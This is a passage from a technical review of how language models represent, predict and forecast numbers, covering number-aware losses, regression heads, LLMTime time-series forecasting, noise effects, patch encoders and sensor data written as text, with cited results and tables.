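Part of the benefit remains even when the loss uses the wrong distances. Zuo and colleagues ran a simplified version of their loss with the values shuffled among the tokens, so that "3" might count as close to "9" and far from "4". On the clocks, accuracy rose from 46.4% to 68.0% with shuffled values and to 68.6% with the true ones. On school maths, shuffled values gave about half the improvement. Much of the gain may therefore come from an extra push towards the correct number token rather than from distance.

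Zheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *DEL*, leave distance out of their loss, which encourages the model to be certain of the correct digit. They argue that models represent the ten digits in only a weak numerical order, and that digits in text often appear in dates, addresses or serial numbers. On seven maths benchmarks, their loss led to more correct answers than the distance-based losses, and the predicted numbers were closer to the right ones.

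Certainty helps in maths problems, which have one right answer, but it can mislead in a forecast. Zheng and colleagues criticise the number token loss for making the probabilities too concentrated. For example, if the next digit is equally likely to be 7, 8 or 9, the distance penalty is smallest when the model puts all its probability on 8. Cross-entropy is smallest when the model gives each digit a probability of one third, so the two parts of the loss favour different predictions.

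Digit-by-digit penalties also ignore place value, as Zausinger and colleagues acknowledge. If the answer is 200, predictions of 199 and 100 get the same penalty for the first digit, because both start with 1 instead of 2. Xu and colleagues partly addressed this problem by writing each decimal number as two new tokens, one for the coarse value and one for the last three decimal places. Training was unstable when it included a distance penalty from the start, so they began with cross-entropy alone, then added a distance penalty for the coarse token and finally one for the fine token.

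### Predicting a value directly

*Better Autoregressive Regression with LLMs via Regression-Aware Fine-Tuning* (Lukasik, Meng and colleagues, 2025) describes two common ways of getting a number out of a language model. One is to train with cross-entropy and sample the digits. The other is to add a *regression head*, a small set of layers that turns a hidden state directly into a number. Engineers usually train the head with squared error, so the loss accounts for distance and place value. The paper's method combines the two. It averages the values of a list of possible numerals, weighted by the model's probabilities, and applies squared error to that average.

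A simple regression head outputs one value with no measure of uncertainty, and it needs the training values rescaled to a narrow range. Other heads output a distribution, such as a histogram or a mixture of bell curves, and can represent both of the trolley's stopping points. *Estimating Numbers without Regression* (2023) suggests replacing the extra head with new tokens that each stand for a range on the number line.

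Song and Bahri compared these heads with digit output by attaching each one to the same kind of small network. They did not use a pretrained language model, so digit output could not benefit from prior familiarity with written numbers. On artificial functions, digit output ranked the values slightly better than a single-value head with five inputs (89.6 against 89.1, where 100 is perfect) and slightly worse with 20 inputs (86.1 against 86.8). On real datasets, digit output did better in most cases. The table shows how well the predicted distributions fitted some of these datasets (lower is better).

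| Dataset | Digits | Histogram | Mixture of bell curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bike | 0.10 | 0.36 | 4.59 |
| Kin 40K | 0.12 | 0.39 | 7.49 |
| Housing | 0.38 | 1.56 | 0.22 |
| Wine | 0.21 | 1.67 | 0.05 |

The mixture was best on some datasets and very poor on others, while the digits were never far off.

For language models, the evidence for written digits is at least as good. When T5 predicted how funny people found a joke, its typical error was 2.01 with cross-entropy, 1.81 with the number token loss and 1.82 with a regression head. In *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*, Park, Chae and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to predict a program's running time from its code. The correlation between the predicted and true rankings was 0.23 with a regression head and 0.61 with written numbers. For memory use, the correlations were 0.65 and 0.93.

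These comparisons show that written numbers can match or beat a regression head on the same model, but a specialised model can still be more accurate than both. When Park and colleagues predicted the energy change as molecules dissolve in water, the typical error was 3.46 kilocalories per mole with the regression head, 2.76 with written numbers, and 1.48 with a specialised model of molecules in three dimensions.

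### Scoring the whole number

Another approach measures the error after the model has written the whole number. *Beyond Token-level Supervision* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2025) does this with *reinforcement learning*. The model writes several complete numbers, a program gives each a reward based on its squared error, and training makes the better ones more likely. If the target is 100, 101 earns a much higher reward than 200, although each has one wrong digit.

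Chen and colleagues tested this on 100 tabular datasets, using small networks rather than language models. To get each prediction from the networks that wrote digits, the researchers averaged 128 samples.

| Output and training | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Single-value head | 0.556 |
| Histogram head | 0.544 |
| Digits, cross-entropy | 0.533 |
| Digits, number token loss | 0.531 |
| Digits, reward for the whole number | 0.515 |

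Accounting for distance digit by digit barely helped. Rewarding the whole number helped more clearly, but it made the samples so similar that their spread no longer indicated how uncertain the prediction was.

Park and colleagues tried to preserve a useful spread by rewarding each answer for what it adds to the others. They score a set of answers with the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS), where lower is better:

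score = average distance from the true value − half the average distance between answers

The second average covers all pairs of answers, including each answer paired with itself. In the paper's example, the true value is 5 and the answers are 3, 4 and 8, so the score is 2 − 1.11 = 0.89. Each answer's reward is how much the score worsens without it.

| Answer | Reward based on squared error | Reward based on the set |
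|---|---|---|
| 3 | −4 | 0.11 |
| 4 | −1 | 0.36 |
| 8 | −9 | 0.36 |

The answer 8 has the largest squared error, but it is as valuable to the set as 4 because it is the only answer above the true value. With this reward, the rank correlation for running time rose from 0.61 to 0.66, while a reward based on squared error resulted in 0.60.

A loss that takes distance into account does not always beat cross-entropy, even when it covers the whole number. In *Training Autoregressive Language Models on Rounded, Bounded, and Censored Numerical Labels*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on simulated data with exact values, using either cross-entropy or CRPS. They scored both versions with CRPS, which should favour the one trained on it, but the cross-entropy version had slightly lower error, at 0.2165 against 0.2197. To save time, the CRPS training used only two randomly chosen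 points of the distribution per example, which may have made it less effective. The result still fits the argument that cross-entropy can teach a model which values are close if it has enough examples.

### Combining several answers

A single sample can be unlikely, so researchers often draw many and combine them. Park and colleagues average 32 samples for each prediction. The best way to combine them depends on which errors matter. The mean minimises the squared error, the median minimises the average distance, and the most frequent value is most often exactly right. Averaging discards any separate peaks. If half the samples put the trolley at 2 metres and half at 8, their mean is 5 metres again.

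A few extreme samples can distort the mean. *Regression Language Models for Code* (2025) writes 72.5 as a plus sign, a minus sign and the digits 1, 7, 2 and 5, meaning +725 × 10⁻¹. If the model writes a plus instead of the minus, the number becomes 7,250. With 31 samples of 72.5 and one of 7,250, the mean is about 297, but the median is still 72.5.

Song and Bahri found that drawing more samples could increase the error of the mean, because it gave outliers more chances to appear. They reduced the problem by training the model to write each number several times and taking a majority vote on every digit. Too many repetitions may make the output harder to learn.

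A program can also calculate the median without sampling, as Yan and colleagues do. Suppose the first digit of a two-digit number is 1 with probability 0.3, 2 with probability 0.6, and 3 with probability 0.1. Numbers starting with 1 cover the lowest 30% of the distribution and numbers starting with 2 the next 60%, so the median starts with 2. The program then finds the second digit in the same way, by looking for the point one third of the way through the distribution of numbers starting with 2, since (0.5 − 0.3) / 0.6 = 1/3. This method also finds other percentiles, so a range for the trolley's position takes two searches.

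### More digits than the data justify

A model can write as many decimals as the format allows, whether or not it has learned anything about them. Averaging adds more decimals, so the mean of 32 positions in whole centimetres may have seven decimals when written in metres, but the extra digits are not evidence that the forecast is more accurate.

Song and Bahri calculated how many digits a given amount of data can support. For a smooth distribution, the error after learning from N examples with k binary digits is roughly

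error = c / 4ᵏ + 2ᵏ / N

where c is larger for distributions with steeper slopes. The first term falls as extra digits make the intervals narrower. The second rises because the same examples have to cover twice as many intervals with each extra digit. For 16,384 examples from a bell curve, the error was lowest at about five binary digits, which give 32 intervals. Three decimal digits would give 1,000 intervals, with only about 16 examples in each on average. The formula assumes that the model can fit any pattern exactly, noise included. With 1,024 examples and more than nine binary digits, digit output did better than the formula predicts, perhaps because the network tends to learn smooth distributions.

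The training data may also be less precise than they look. A reading of 1.2, rounded to one decimal, means any value from 1.15 up to 1.25. If a program writes it as 1.200, cross-entropy teaches the model that the last two digits are zeros. Yan and colleagues instead train the model on the total probability of all the numerals that the reading allows:

loss = −log(total probability of the interval)

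The program can calculate the total probability of an interval without checking every number in it. Every number from 440 to 449 starts with 44, so their total probability is the probability that the model writes "44", and the loss does not constrain the last digit. For an interval such as 237 to 684, the program can calculate the total for all 448 numbers from the digit probabilities along the two endpoints.

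The same loss can handle a distance sensor that reports only "more than 20 metres", by adding up the probability of every larger number. Yan and colleagues tested this on simulated data that contained only rounded values and upper or lower limits. It reduced the error in the learned distribution by 80% compared with replacing each report with a single number. When the data included a few exact values, the model trained on single-number replacements learned large jumps in probability near the centres of the rounding intervals, which the true distribution did not have.

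## Forecasting time series from numbers in a prompt

A *time series* is a sequence of measurements in time order, such as a trolley's position once a second. To forecast one with a language model, a program writes the past readings into the prompt, the model continues the text, and the program reads the continuation as a forecast. *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters* (Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) made this practical with a method called LLMTime. The method is *zero-shot*, meaning the model gets no training on the series and no solved examples.

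### From readings to digits and back

If the sensor has recorded positions of 9.90, 9.11, 10.02, 9.46 and 9.75 metres, LLMTime divides them all by the same number so that large values don't waste tokens. It then writes the results with a fixed number of decimals and leaves out the decimal point. For GPT-3, it also puts spaces between the digits.

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
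| Position in metres | 9.90 | 9.11 | 10.02 | 9.46 | 9.75 |
| Divided by 9.90 | 1.000 | 0.920 | 1.012 | 0.956 | 0.985 |
| Without the point | 1000 | 920 | 1012 | 956 | 985 |
| With spaces | 1 0 0 0 | 9 2 0 | 1 0 1 2 | 9 5 6 | 9 8 5 |

The readings are separated by commas, so the whole prompt is "1 0 0 0 , 9 2 0 , 1 0 1 2 , 9 5 6 , 9 8 5 ,". It contains no instructions.

Leaving out the decimal point loses no information, because the last digit always counts thousandths. This avoids the problem with 9.9 and 9.11. The first digit's place value can still vary, since 920 has three digits and 1012 has four, but Gruver and colleagues allow this on purpose. They divide the readings by a percentile (here the 75th, which is 9.90) instead of the maximum, so a few scaled readings are above 1. These give the model examples of numbers gaining a digit and let it forecast values higher than any in the prompt.

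Putting spaces between digits stops GPT-3's tokeniser from splitting numbers irregularly. Llama 2's tokeniser already gives each digit its own token, so the spaces only lengthen the prompt, and they made Llama 2's forecasts worse. Because the spaces helped one model and hurt the other, they probably work by changing how numbers are tokenised, not by making numbers clearer in general.

The model continues the prompt about 20 times, and the program takes the median at each future step. For example, if three samples gave the next position as 941, 990 and 1004, the median would be 990. Putting the decimal point back and multiplying by 9.90 gives 0.990 × 9.90 = 9.80 metres. The spread of the samples shows how uncertain the forecast is. The digit probabilities also define a density, as described in the previous section.

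LLMTime forecasts each column of a dataset separately, so it cannot use a car's speed, for example, to predict its engine temperature.

### What LLMTime achieved in 2023

Gruver and colleagues ran LLMTime with GPT-3 and Llama 2 70B on three collections of time series, containing 29 datasets. They compared it with neural networks trained on each series and with ARIMA, a classical statistical method that predicts each value from recent values and errors. LLMTime had the lowest or second-lowest average error on every collection. It did even better on measures that reward a realistic spread of forecasts, such as CRPS. It also beat PromptCast, an earlier method that put the raw numbers into a question in ordinary English.

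Gruver and colleagues argue that models trained on text can forecast time series because they give higher probability to continuations that follow simple rules. After 4.2, 8.6, 1.0, 4.2, 8.6, a model can predict 1.0 by copying, without using the size of any of the numbers. To continue 0.2, 1.6, 3.0, 4.4, it has to add 1.4. A good forecast of a trend is therefore stronger evidence that a model uses magnitude than a good forecast of a repeating series. GPT-3 could continue many simple patterns but only sometimes managed combinations of them.

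Better language models generally made better forecasts, but GPT-4's CRPS was considerably worse than GPT-3's on the eight series of one collection. Gruver and colleagues offer two explanations.

The first is how the tokeniser splits numbers. In GPT-3's vocabulary, a space and the digit after it form a single token, so a number written with spaces between its digits becomes one token per digit. GPT-4's tokeniser keeps the space separate, which clutters the sequence with extra tokens, as happened with Llama 2. If the spaces are removed, it groups the digits in threes.

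The second explanation is the training that turns a base model into a chat assistant, in particular reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers people prefer. This training can harm a model's *calibration*. A well-calibrated forecaster's 80% ranges contain the true value about 80% of the time.

The Llama 2 results favour the second explanation. The chat versions mostly forecast worse than the base versions, although both use the same tokeniser. This does not rule out a tokeniser effect in GPT-4, where the tokeniser and the chat training changed together. GPT-4 did well on artificial series that followed an exact rule, so its problem was mainly with series that have a random component, where a good forecast has to express uncertainty.

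### Small noise, large errors

Later work was less favourable. In *Revisiting LLMs as Zero-Shot Time-Series Forecasters* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025), LLMTime with Llama 3.1 70B did about as well as the older neural networks from the 2023 comparison but worse than newer ones. It also did worse than linear models, which predict each future value as a weighted sum of past ones. The linear models were trained only on the readings in the prompt, and training and forecasting with them took less time than running LLMTime with a small Llama model.

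The comparison slightly favoured the linear models. They learned from all the columns of a dataset together, while the language model received one at a time. Park, Lee and colleagues also drew only five samples per forecast, compared with 20 in the original work.

They traced much of the problem to noise. GPT-4 continued clean mathematical curves almost perfectly, including a wave that grows steadily larger. When they added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to curves on a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4's error rose sharply. They then added noise to eight real series, and the table shows the average error before and after.

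| Model | Original series | With noise | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.888 | 0.883 | −0.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.721 | 1.031 | +43% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.720 | 0.778 | +8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.701 | 0.887 | +27% |
| GPT-4 | 0.696 | 0.733 | +5% |
| Linear model | 0.707 | 0.706 | −0.2% |

Without noise, GPT-4 and the 70B version of Llama 3 did slightly better than the linear model on this measure, but every language model did worse than the linear model once noise was added.

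Park, Lee and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that tokens amplify small changes. For example, a tiny move from 0.499 to 0.501 changes all three decimal digits. They found that Llama 3's performance dropped much more than Llama 2's at both sizes. This fits their suspicion, because changing one digit in Llama 3 can replace a whole three-digit token. But the two generations also differ in their training data and many other ways.

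Attempts to fix the problem had little success. On one dataset, smoothing the series before forecasting reduced GPT-4o's error from 0.232 to 0.200 but raised Llama 3.1 70B's from 0.246 to 0.266. The better of two linear models had an error of 0.182 without smoothing. Longer histories helped the linear models much more than the language models.

Forecast accuracy also depends on how a program writes missing readings. When Park, Lee and colleagues overwrote some readings with a constant, as faulty loggers do when they record a zero, GPT-4's error rose by 31%. LLMTime writes "NaN" (not a number) for a gap, which the model can treat as a missing value. With this notation, Llama 2 70B remained competitive with conventional methods that fill gaps by interpolation.

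### Adding noise on purpose

In *Enhancing Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasting in Off-the-Shelf LLMs via Noise Injection*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that adding noise to the series improved these forecasts. Their method makes several copies of the series and adds different random noise to each. In a series of monthly milk production, for example, 518, 473, 600, 626 becomes 520, 471, 599, 626. The model receives each copy in LLMTime's format, and the final forecast is the median over all the copies.

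Adding noise improved on plain LLMTime in 42 of 45 tests, which covered nine models at five noise levels on one series of electrical transformer measurements. The table shows the improvement for four of the models, with noise levels given as a share of the series' standard deviation.

| Model | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 23% | −2% | 11% | 29% | 3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63% | 63% | 14% | −4% | 16% |
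| DeepSeek-V3 | 0% | 2% | 1% | 4% | 3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 9% | 13% | 11% | 7% | 29% |

The improvement varies unevenly with the noise level. For GPT-4 it goes from 23% to −2% to 11%, so chance probably accounts for a good part of these figures.

The main results also leave the size of the benefit uncertain. The first version of the paper reported the method's best result over all noise levels, which overstates its accuracy. In the July version, which added *Prompting* to the title, Yin and colleagues (2026) chose the noise level on separate validation data. This stricter procedure should not lower the errors, but on a series of Istanbul traffic the error fell from 0.181 to 0.094, while the error for plain LLMTime stayed at 0.330, so something else in the set-up must have changed.

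The most trustworthy evidence comes from series that could not have been in any model's training data. On six kinds of randomly generated series, the noise reduced GPT-3.5's error by 7% to 17%. The noise also improved forecasts of share prices from 2025 and of private network data, though some of the gains were very small.

Yin and colleagues also offer a proof that noise helps, but it shows only that noise does not increase the forecast minus the true value, with its sign kept. If the forecast is already too low, noise that lowers it further meets this condition but makes the error larger.

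The two findings about noise are compatible. Park, Lee and colleagues got their most striking result on curves that follow an exact rule, where noise destroys the regularity that the model was continuing. Real series are already noisy, so adding a little more does less harm. Taking the median of forecasts from differently altered copies of a series can also cancel errors that depend on one particular string of digits. LLMTime takes a median too, but all its samples continue the same string.

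Both results suggest that models rely too much on the exact digits. If a model forecast from the sizes of the readings, changing 0.532 to 0.533 would hardly affect its forecast. Misread magnitude is less likely to be the main cause, because GPT-4 did well on the clean growing wave, which it could not have continued by copying earlier values. But a model that used magnitude more would depend less on the digits, so the two explanations overlap. A more direct test would multiply a whole series by, say, 1.07 before writing it out. This changes most of the digits but none of the ratios between readings, so a model that relied on relative size should make the same forecast once the program divides its output by 1.07.

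Forecasts can also be fragile for reasons other than written digits. In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found that deliberately crafted changes to the input did far more damage than random noise. Their experiments included LLMTime with several language models and TimeGPT, a forecasting model trained on time series instead of text.

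### Continuing a physical process

Some of the best evidence for forecasting from written numbers comes from physics. In *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (Bao, Boullé and colleagues, 2025), language models continued the solutions of partial differential equations, which describe how a quantity changes over both space and time. The main example was the Allen–Cahn equation, a model of how the components of a metal alloy separate:

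∂u/∂t = 0.001 ∂²u/∂x² − 2(u³ − u)

Here u is the composition at each point x along a line. The first term on the right smooths out differences between neighbouring points, and the second pushes u towards −1 or 1 at each point.

Bao and colleagues converted every value into an integer from 150 to 850:

integer = 150 + 700 × (u − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

If the values range from −1 to 1, then 0.3 becomes 605. Rounding shifts a value by at most 1/1,400 of the range. Commas separate the points along the line, and semicolons separate the time steps. The models received only these numbers, without the equation or any instructions. In Llama 3, each three-digit integer is a single token, so the model cannot misalign the digits, but it must have learned how the token 605 relates to 604 and 606.

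In the first test, the models predicted the values at 14 points for one further moment. With only two earlier moments in the prompt, they mostly imitated the format. From about ten moments onwards, the error roughly halved whenever the number of moments doubled, and Llama 3.1 8B matched and sometimes beat two standard numerical methods, although these methods use the equation itself. This is less surprising given that the total time span was fixed, so more moments also meant shorter steps, with less change to predict in each.

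The error grew roughly in proportion to the number of points the model had to write for each moment, and grew fastest in the smallest model. Conventional methods normally do not lose accuracy on a finer grid. When the models predicted several steps in a row from their own predictions, errors accumulated as a power of the number of steps. This is slower than exponential growth, in which every step multiplies the error by the same factor.

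These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that tokenisation keeps magnitude out of the model. The equation makes each new value depend on the sizes of neighbouring values, and Bao and colleagues chose step lengths at which copying the previous time step would predict the next one poorly. But the solutions are smooth and free of noise, like the curves that GPT-4 continued so well, and sensor data are rarely that clean.

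The error patterns also suggest how to format a prompt. Three digits were enough here, and extra decimals would have added tokens that, in a real recording, mostly represent noise. Asking for fewer values at a time should help, although Bao and colleagues tested this with points in space, not separate sensors.

### Feeding the series in as vectors

Many systems that combine a language model with time series cut the series into *patches*, short stretches of perhaps 32 readings, instead of writing the readings as digits. A small network, the encoder, turns each patch into a vector of the same length as a token's embedding. The language model processes these vectors, and a second small network, the decoder, turns its output into a forecast. Because the readings bypass the text tokeniser, the success or failure of these systems shows whether training on text is useful for forecasting, but is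 not evidence about how language models handle written digits.

In *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024) took three popular forecasting systems built on language models and either removed the language model or replaced it with a single basic layer. The forecasts did not get worse, and in most cases they improved. Language models pretrained on text also did no better than the same models trained from scratch, even when there was little data.

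In *From Tokenizer Bias to Backbone Capability*, presented at the KDD conference in 2026, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025) argue that such tests cannot settle the question. (Their "tokenizer" is the patch encoder, not a text tokenizer.) They built three identically structured versions of GPT-2. One kept its training on text, one was trained on time series, and one had weights that passed the input through mostly unchanged. They froze all three and trained only the encoder and decoder on small datasets. The three versions forecast about equally well, so the encoder and decoder accounted for most of the accuracy and hid any contribution from GPT-2 itself.

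Testing on a new dataset does not solve this if the encoder was trained on only one other dataset. Zhang and colleagues tested several encoder and decoder pairs on data from electrical transformers. A pair trained on electricity use had a squared error of 0.368, close to the 0.362 of a pair trained on the transformer data. A pair trained on exchange rates had an error of 1.079. The score mostly reflected how similar the training and test datasets were. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained the encoder and decoder on a large and varied collection of data. The language model then showed some promise, but it did not consistently beat models trained on time series.

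Qiu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of LLMs in Time Series Forecasting*, reached a more positive conclusion with a much larger experiment. They trained two GPT-2-based systems on 55 datasets together and kept seven others only for testing. The full collection had more than 8 billion readings. One system kept the language model frozen and expressed each patch in terms of the model's word embeddings. The other fine-tuned the language model along with the rest of the system. The table shows the average error on some of the datasets.

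| Dataset | Frozen, with language model | Same system without it | Fine-tuned after text training | Fine-tuned from random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity use | 0.268 | 0.255 | 0.265 | 0.274 |
| Road traffic | 0.278 | 0.263 | 0.293 | 0.288 |
| Exchange rates | 0.389 | 0.407 | 0.402 | 0.465 |
| Wind (new) | 0.737 | 0.769 | 0.722 | 0.755 |
| NASDAQ shares (new) | 0.635 | 0.922 | 0.640 | 0.672 |
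| PEMS traffic (new) | 0.301 | 0.317 | 0.332 | 0.314 |

"New" marks datasets that were not in the training collection. The frozen language model reduced the error on six of the seven new datasets and six of the ten familiar ones. Comparing the last two columns is the most direct test of text training, because the two systems have the same size and structure. Text training helped on five of the seven new datasets and seven of the ten familiar ones.

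These results conflict less with those of Tan and colleagues than the papers' titles suggest. Qiu and colleagues also found that removing the language model sometimes helped on familiar datasets. The language model helped most clearly on new datasets and on series whose typical values shift over time, such as share prices. Replacing GPT-2 with Qwen3, a stronger language model, did not consistently improve the forecasts.

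### Comparison with dedicated forecasting models

Some dedicated models are also zero-shot, meaning that once trained on large collections of time series, they can forecast new data without further training. Qiu and colleagues compared their frozen system with three such models on the seven new datasets. Its squared error was lower than that of Chronos and UniTS on all seven, and lower than that of Moirai on five.

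This is the most favourable recent result for language models, but the three rivals date from 2024, and both Chronos and Moirai have had newer versions since. Qiu and colleagues also used the rivals as published, so differences in training data may explain part of the gap. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by giving all their models the same structure, and found no consistent advantage for text training. Most importantly, Qiu and colleagues' system uses patches and has extensive training on time series, so its success does not apply to a chat model that receives a column of numbers in a prompt.

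With digits in a prompt, the language models did worse than the linear models, which is the more relevant comparison. Yin and colleagues report that their noisy prompts beat a range of neural networks, but some of these networks were weak baselines. On one kind of randomly generated series, plain LLMTime had an error of 0.104, ARIMA 0.123 and the neural networks between 0.77 and 0.81. That comparison did not include the linear models. The language models in both studies are also old, with GPT-4o and Qwen3 4B among the newest, so the results may understate what current frontier models can do.

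Anyone who plans to forecast sensor readings from a prompt can check with little computation whether a language model is worth using, by fitting a linear model to the same readings. If the language model's forecasts are not more accurate on data held out from both models, there is little reason to use the extra computation it requires.

### When text makes a language model worth using

A purely numerical method uses only past readings. Suppose that, according to a maintenance notice, the trolley will stand at 2 metres from noon. The morning's positions give no sign of this, so even a perfect numerical forecaster would get the afternoon wrong, whereas a language model can read the notice.

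The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) says the evidence that language models can forecast numerical data is mixed. It says training them to forecast is most justified when the task involves unstructured text or genuinely new events, or when decision-makers need explanations. Park, Lee and colleagues are sceptical of forecasting from numbers alone and also see more promise in combining numbers with text. They cite the 2024 benchmark *Context is Key*, on which models that used relevant background information clearly outperformed purely numerical ones.

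Text also helped in Qiu and colleagues' experiments, where the prompts named the dataset, described its background and listed some statistics of the recent readings. Without the prompts, the forecasts were noticeably worse, especially on new datasets. Richer prompts mattered more than a stronger language model.

A system can divide the work so that the language model never reads the raw series. In *BALM-TSF* (Zhou, Schöner and colleagues, 2025), an encoder processes the readings as patches, while GPT-2 receives a short description with the minimum, maximum, median, trend and strongest repeating intervals. Zhou and colleagues justify this partly by arguing that splitting numbers irregularly makes it harder for models to infer their magnitude. But the description still contains written numbers, so the system's good results do not test that argument. The statistics also come from readings the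 encoder already has, whereas a maintenance notice would add new information.

A model's explanation of a pattern needs more caution, because it may not describe how the model made its forecast. Gruver and colleagues gave GPT-4 a series and the code for several functions, and asked which function had produced the series. GPT-4 did much better than chance when it reasoned step by step, but it was better at continuing such series than at identifying the functions that produced them.

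One can test whether the text helps by running the same system with and without it and comparing both with a numerical forecaster. The survey recommends such comparisons, but warns that removing the language model while also changing the encoder or the preprocessing tests a different system. For the trolley, a fair test would use days when the notices announced something unusual, because past positions may be enough to forecast ordinary days.

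## Reading sensor recordings written as text

Besides forecasting how a recording will continue, people want to interpret it, for example to tell whether someone wearing a watch was walking or cycling, or whether a heartbeat is irregular. A language model can answer such questions in a word or two, but it may have to read thousands of numbers first.

### An early warning about tokens

In *The first step is the hardest* (2023; journal version 2024), Spathis and Kawsar describe the problem for data from wearable devices and health records. They ran 200 rows of WISDM, a public collection of phone and watch recordings, through OpenAI's tokeniser. Each row contained a participant number, an activity code, a timestamp and the acceleration along three axes. The tokeniser split each timestamp and acceleration into several pieces, and merged the minus sign of negative readings with the comma before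 it.

Spathis and Kawsar argue that this representation "cannot allow for any meaningful inference", but they did not test how well any model could read it. Their conclusion goes too far because the direction of the acceleration is still in the input. They say that merging a minus sign with the comma before it disregards the direction, but the merged token is different from the token for a comma alone. A model has to learn that the merged token makes the next number negative. Putting a space after each comma would avoid the merger.

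They review more direct evidence from an earlier paper, *Large Language Models are Few-Shot Health Learners* (2023), in which researchers gave a language model data from wearables and asked it about heart rhythm, activity and stress. The model did poorly on most tasks without examples, and only somewhat better with a few solved examples in the prompt. Its performance improved greatly when the researchers trained a small set of extra input vectors on 3 to 25 examples per task.

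Spathis and Kawsar suspect that tokenisation caused the poor results. But they also assume that the readings reached the model as ordinary text, and the extra vectors did not change how the tokeniser split them. If so, the tokens already contained much of the necessary information, and the model mainly needed to learn to use it. Yuchi and colleagues found something similar when they fine-tuned models to compare numbers.

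### What a recording costs in tokens

Even if a model reads every number correctly, the recording may be too long for the prompt. Parker, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *TSLLM*, give the example of a ten-second electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. It has 12 channels, called leads, with 100 readings a second:

12 leads × 100 readings × 10 seconds = 12,000 readings

The 12,000 readings took 84,000 tokens, or seven per reading. A tokeniser that gives each digit its own token uses seven for a reading such as −0.125, counting the minus sign, four digits, the decimal point and a comma. Grouping digits in threes would reduce this to five, but the recording would still take 60,000 tokens. At seven tokens per reading, an hour of recording would take about 30 million tokens.

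Long prompts are also slow to process. A standard language model compares each token with all the tokens before it, so the number of pairs grows with the square of the prompt's length. Parker and colleagues' encoder turns every 32 readings into one vector, which would reduce the electrocardiogram to about 375 vectors. The text version is 224 times as long and involves about 50,000 times as many pairs.

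When a recording does not fit in the prompt, a program has to truncate it or reduce it to fewer values. Siam, Showmik and colleagues (2025) warn in *On-device Large Multi-modal Agent for Human Activity Recognition* that truncating long prompts loses valuable information. Averaging loses information too. Suppose someone's heart rate is 70 beats a minute at rest and 110 during a six-minute walk. If the whole walk falls within one ten-minute window, the average is 94, but if it is split evenly between two windows, both averages are 82. A model cannot recover the peak of 110 from these averages, even if it reads them correctly.

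Slow sensors cause much less difficulty. A glucose monitor that takes a reading every five minutes produces 288 a day. A reading such as 112, with its comma, takes two tokens if the tokenizer keeps three digits together and four if it splits them, so a day takes roughly 600 to 1,200 tokens. According to *LLM-Powered Personalized Glycemic Assessment in Type 2 Diabetes with Wearable Sensor Data* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026), language models have shown promise on short glucose recordings written as text, but long-term trends still require specialist knowledge and explicit modelling. Ten days of readings would take at most about 12,000 tokens, which current models can accept, so a length limit alone does not explain the difficulty with longer recordings.

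### General language models on wearable data

In *SensorLM*, Zhang, Ayush and colleagues (2025) compared two general language models with a model they had trained on data from Fitbit and Pixel watches. Each recording covered one day and contained 26 features per minute, such as heart rate, steps and skin temperature. Its 37,440 values would take more than 200,000 tokens as text, so the general models received a table of ten-minute averages. The prompt defined every feature and gave its unit, although several accelerometer features had only arbitrary units.

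The models had to identify an activity from the day's data without any training on the task. The table shows the probability that a model gives a higher score to a recording with the activity than to one without it, so 0.5 is chance.

| Task | Gemma 3 27B | Gemini 2.0 Flash | SensorLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 activities | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.84 |
| Four outdoor sports | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.83 |
| Cardio or strength training | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
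| Moving or stationary exercise | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.61 |

The general models were close to chance on every task. But SensorLM received the readings minute by minute and had trained on 59.7 million hours of similar data, with captions that often named the activity. The general models received a table of averages for the whole day and had to identify an activity that may have lasted only a few minutes. The experiment shows that this way of using a language model fails, but not whether the written numbers caused the failure.

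Newer models still have this problem. Rastogi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE-TS*, prompted several of them to identify activities step by step on seven public datasets. They scored the models by F1, which penalises both missed activities and false alarms and is 100% for a perfect model. GPT-OSS 120B, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B averaged between 17% and 19%, while a conventional classifier without a language model averaged 78%.

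Long inputs can't be the only reason. On USC-HAD, which has only six channels, the three models scored between 10% and 13%. They scored highest, about 30%, on CAPTURE-24, a dataset of everyday life.

The instruction to reason step by step may have made the results worse. Rastogi and colleagues trained versions of their own model, which receives sensor data as vectors, to answer in different formats. The version that wrote only the activity scored 76%, while the one that first wrote ordinary step-by-step reasoning scored 59%. Only a stricter format, which required the model to cite evidence for every claim, improved the score, to 81%. These differences came from training, so they may not carry over to models that are only prompted.

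Medical recordings show a similar gap. On yes-or-no questions about electrocardiograms, Parker and colleagues report 56% correct answers for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 50% for OpenAI's o4-mini and 85% for their own model, TsLLM. TsLLM was trained on questions from the same dataset, whereas the other two received only a few examples in the prompt.

### Replacing the raw numbers

Engineers commonly avoid writing out every reading by calculating summary statistics, drawing a plot for a model that accepts images, or training an encoder that turns the signal into vectors.

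**Summary statistics** are the simplest. Siam and colleagues divide recordings into windows of 200 time steps with nine channels, so each window holds 1,800 readings. For the accelerometer and gyroscope, they calculate the mean, standard deviation and range along each axis. They also measure how quickly the signal repeats and how its energy is spread across frequencies.

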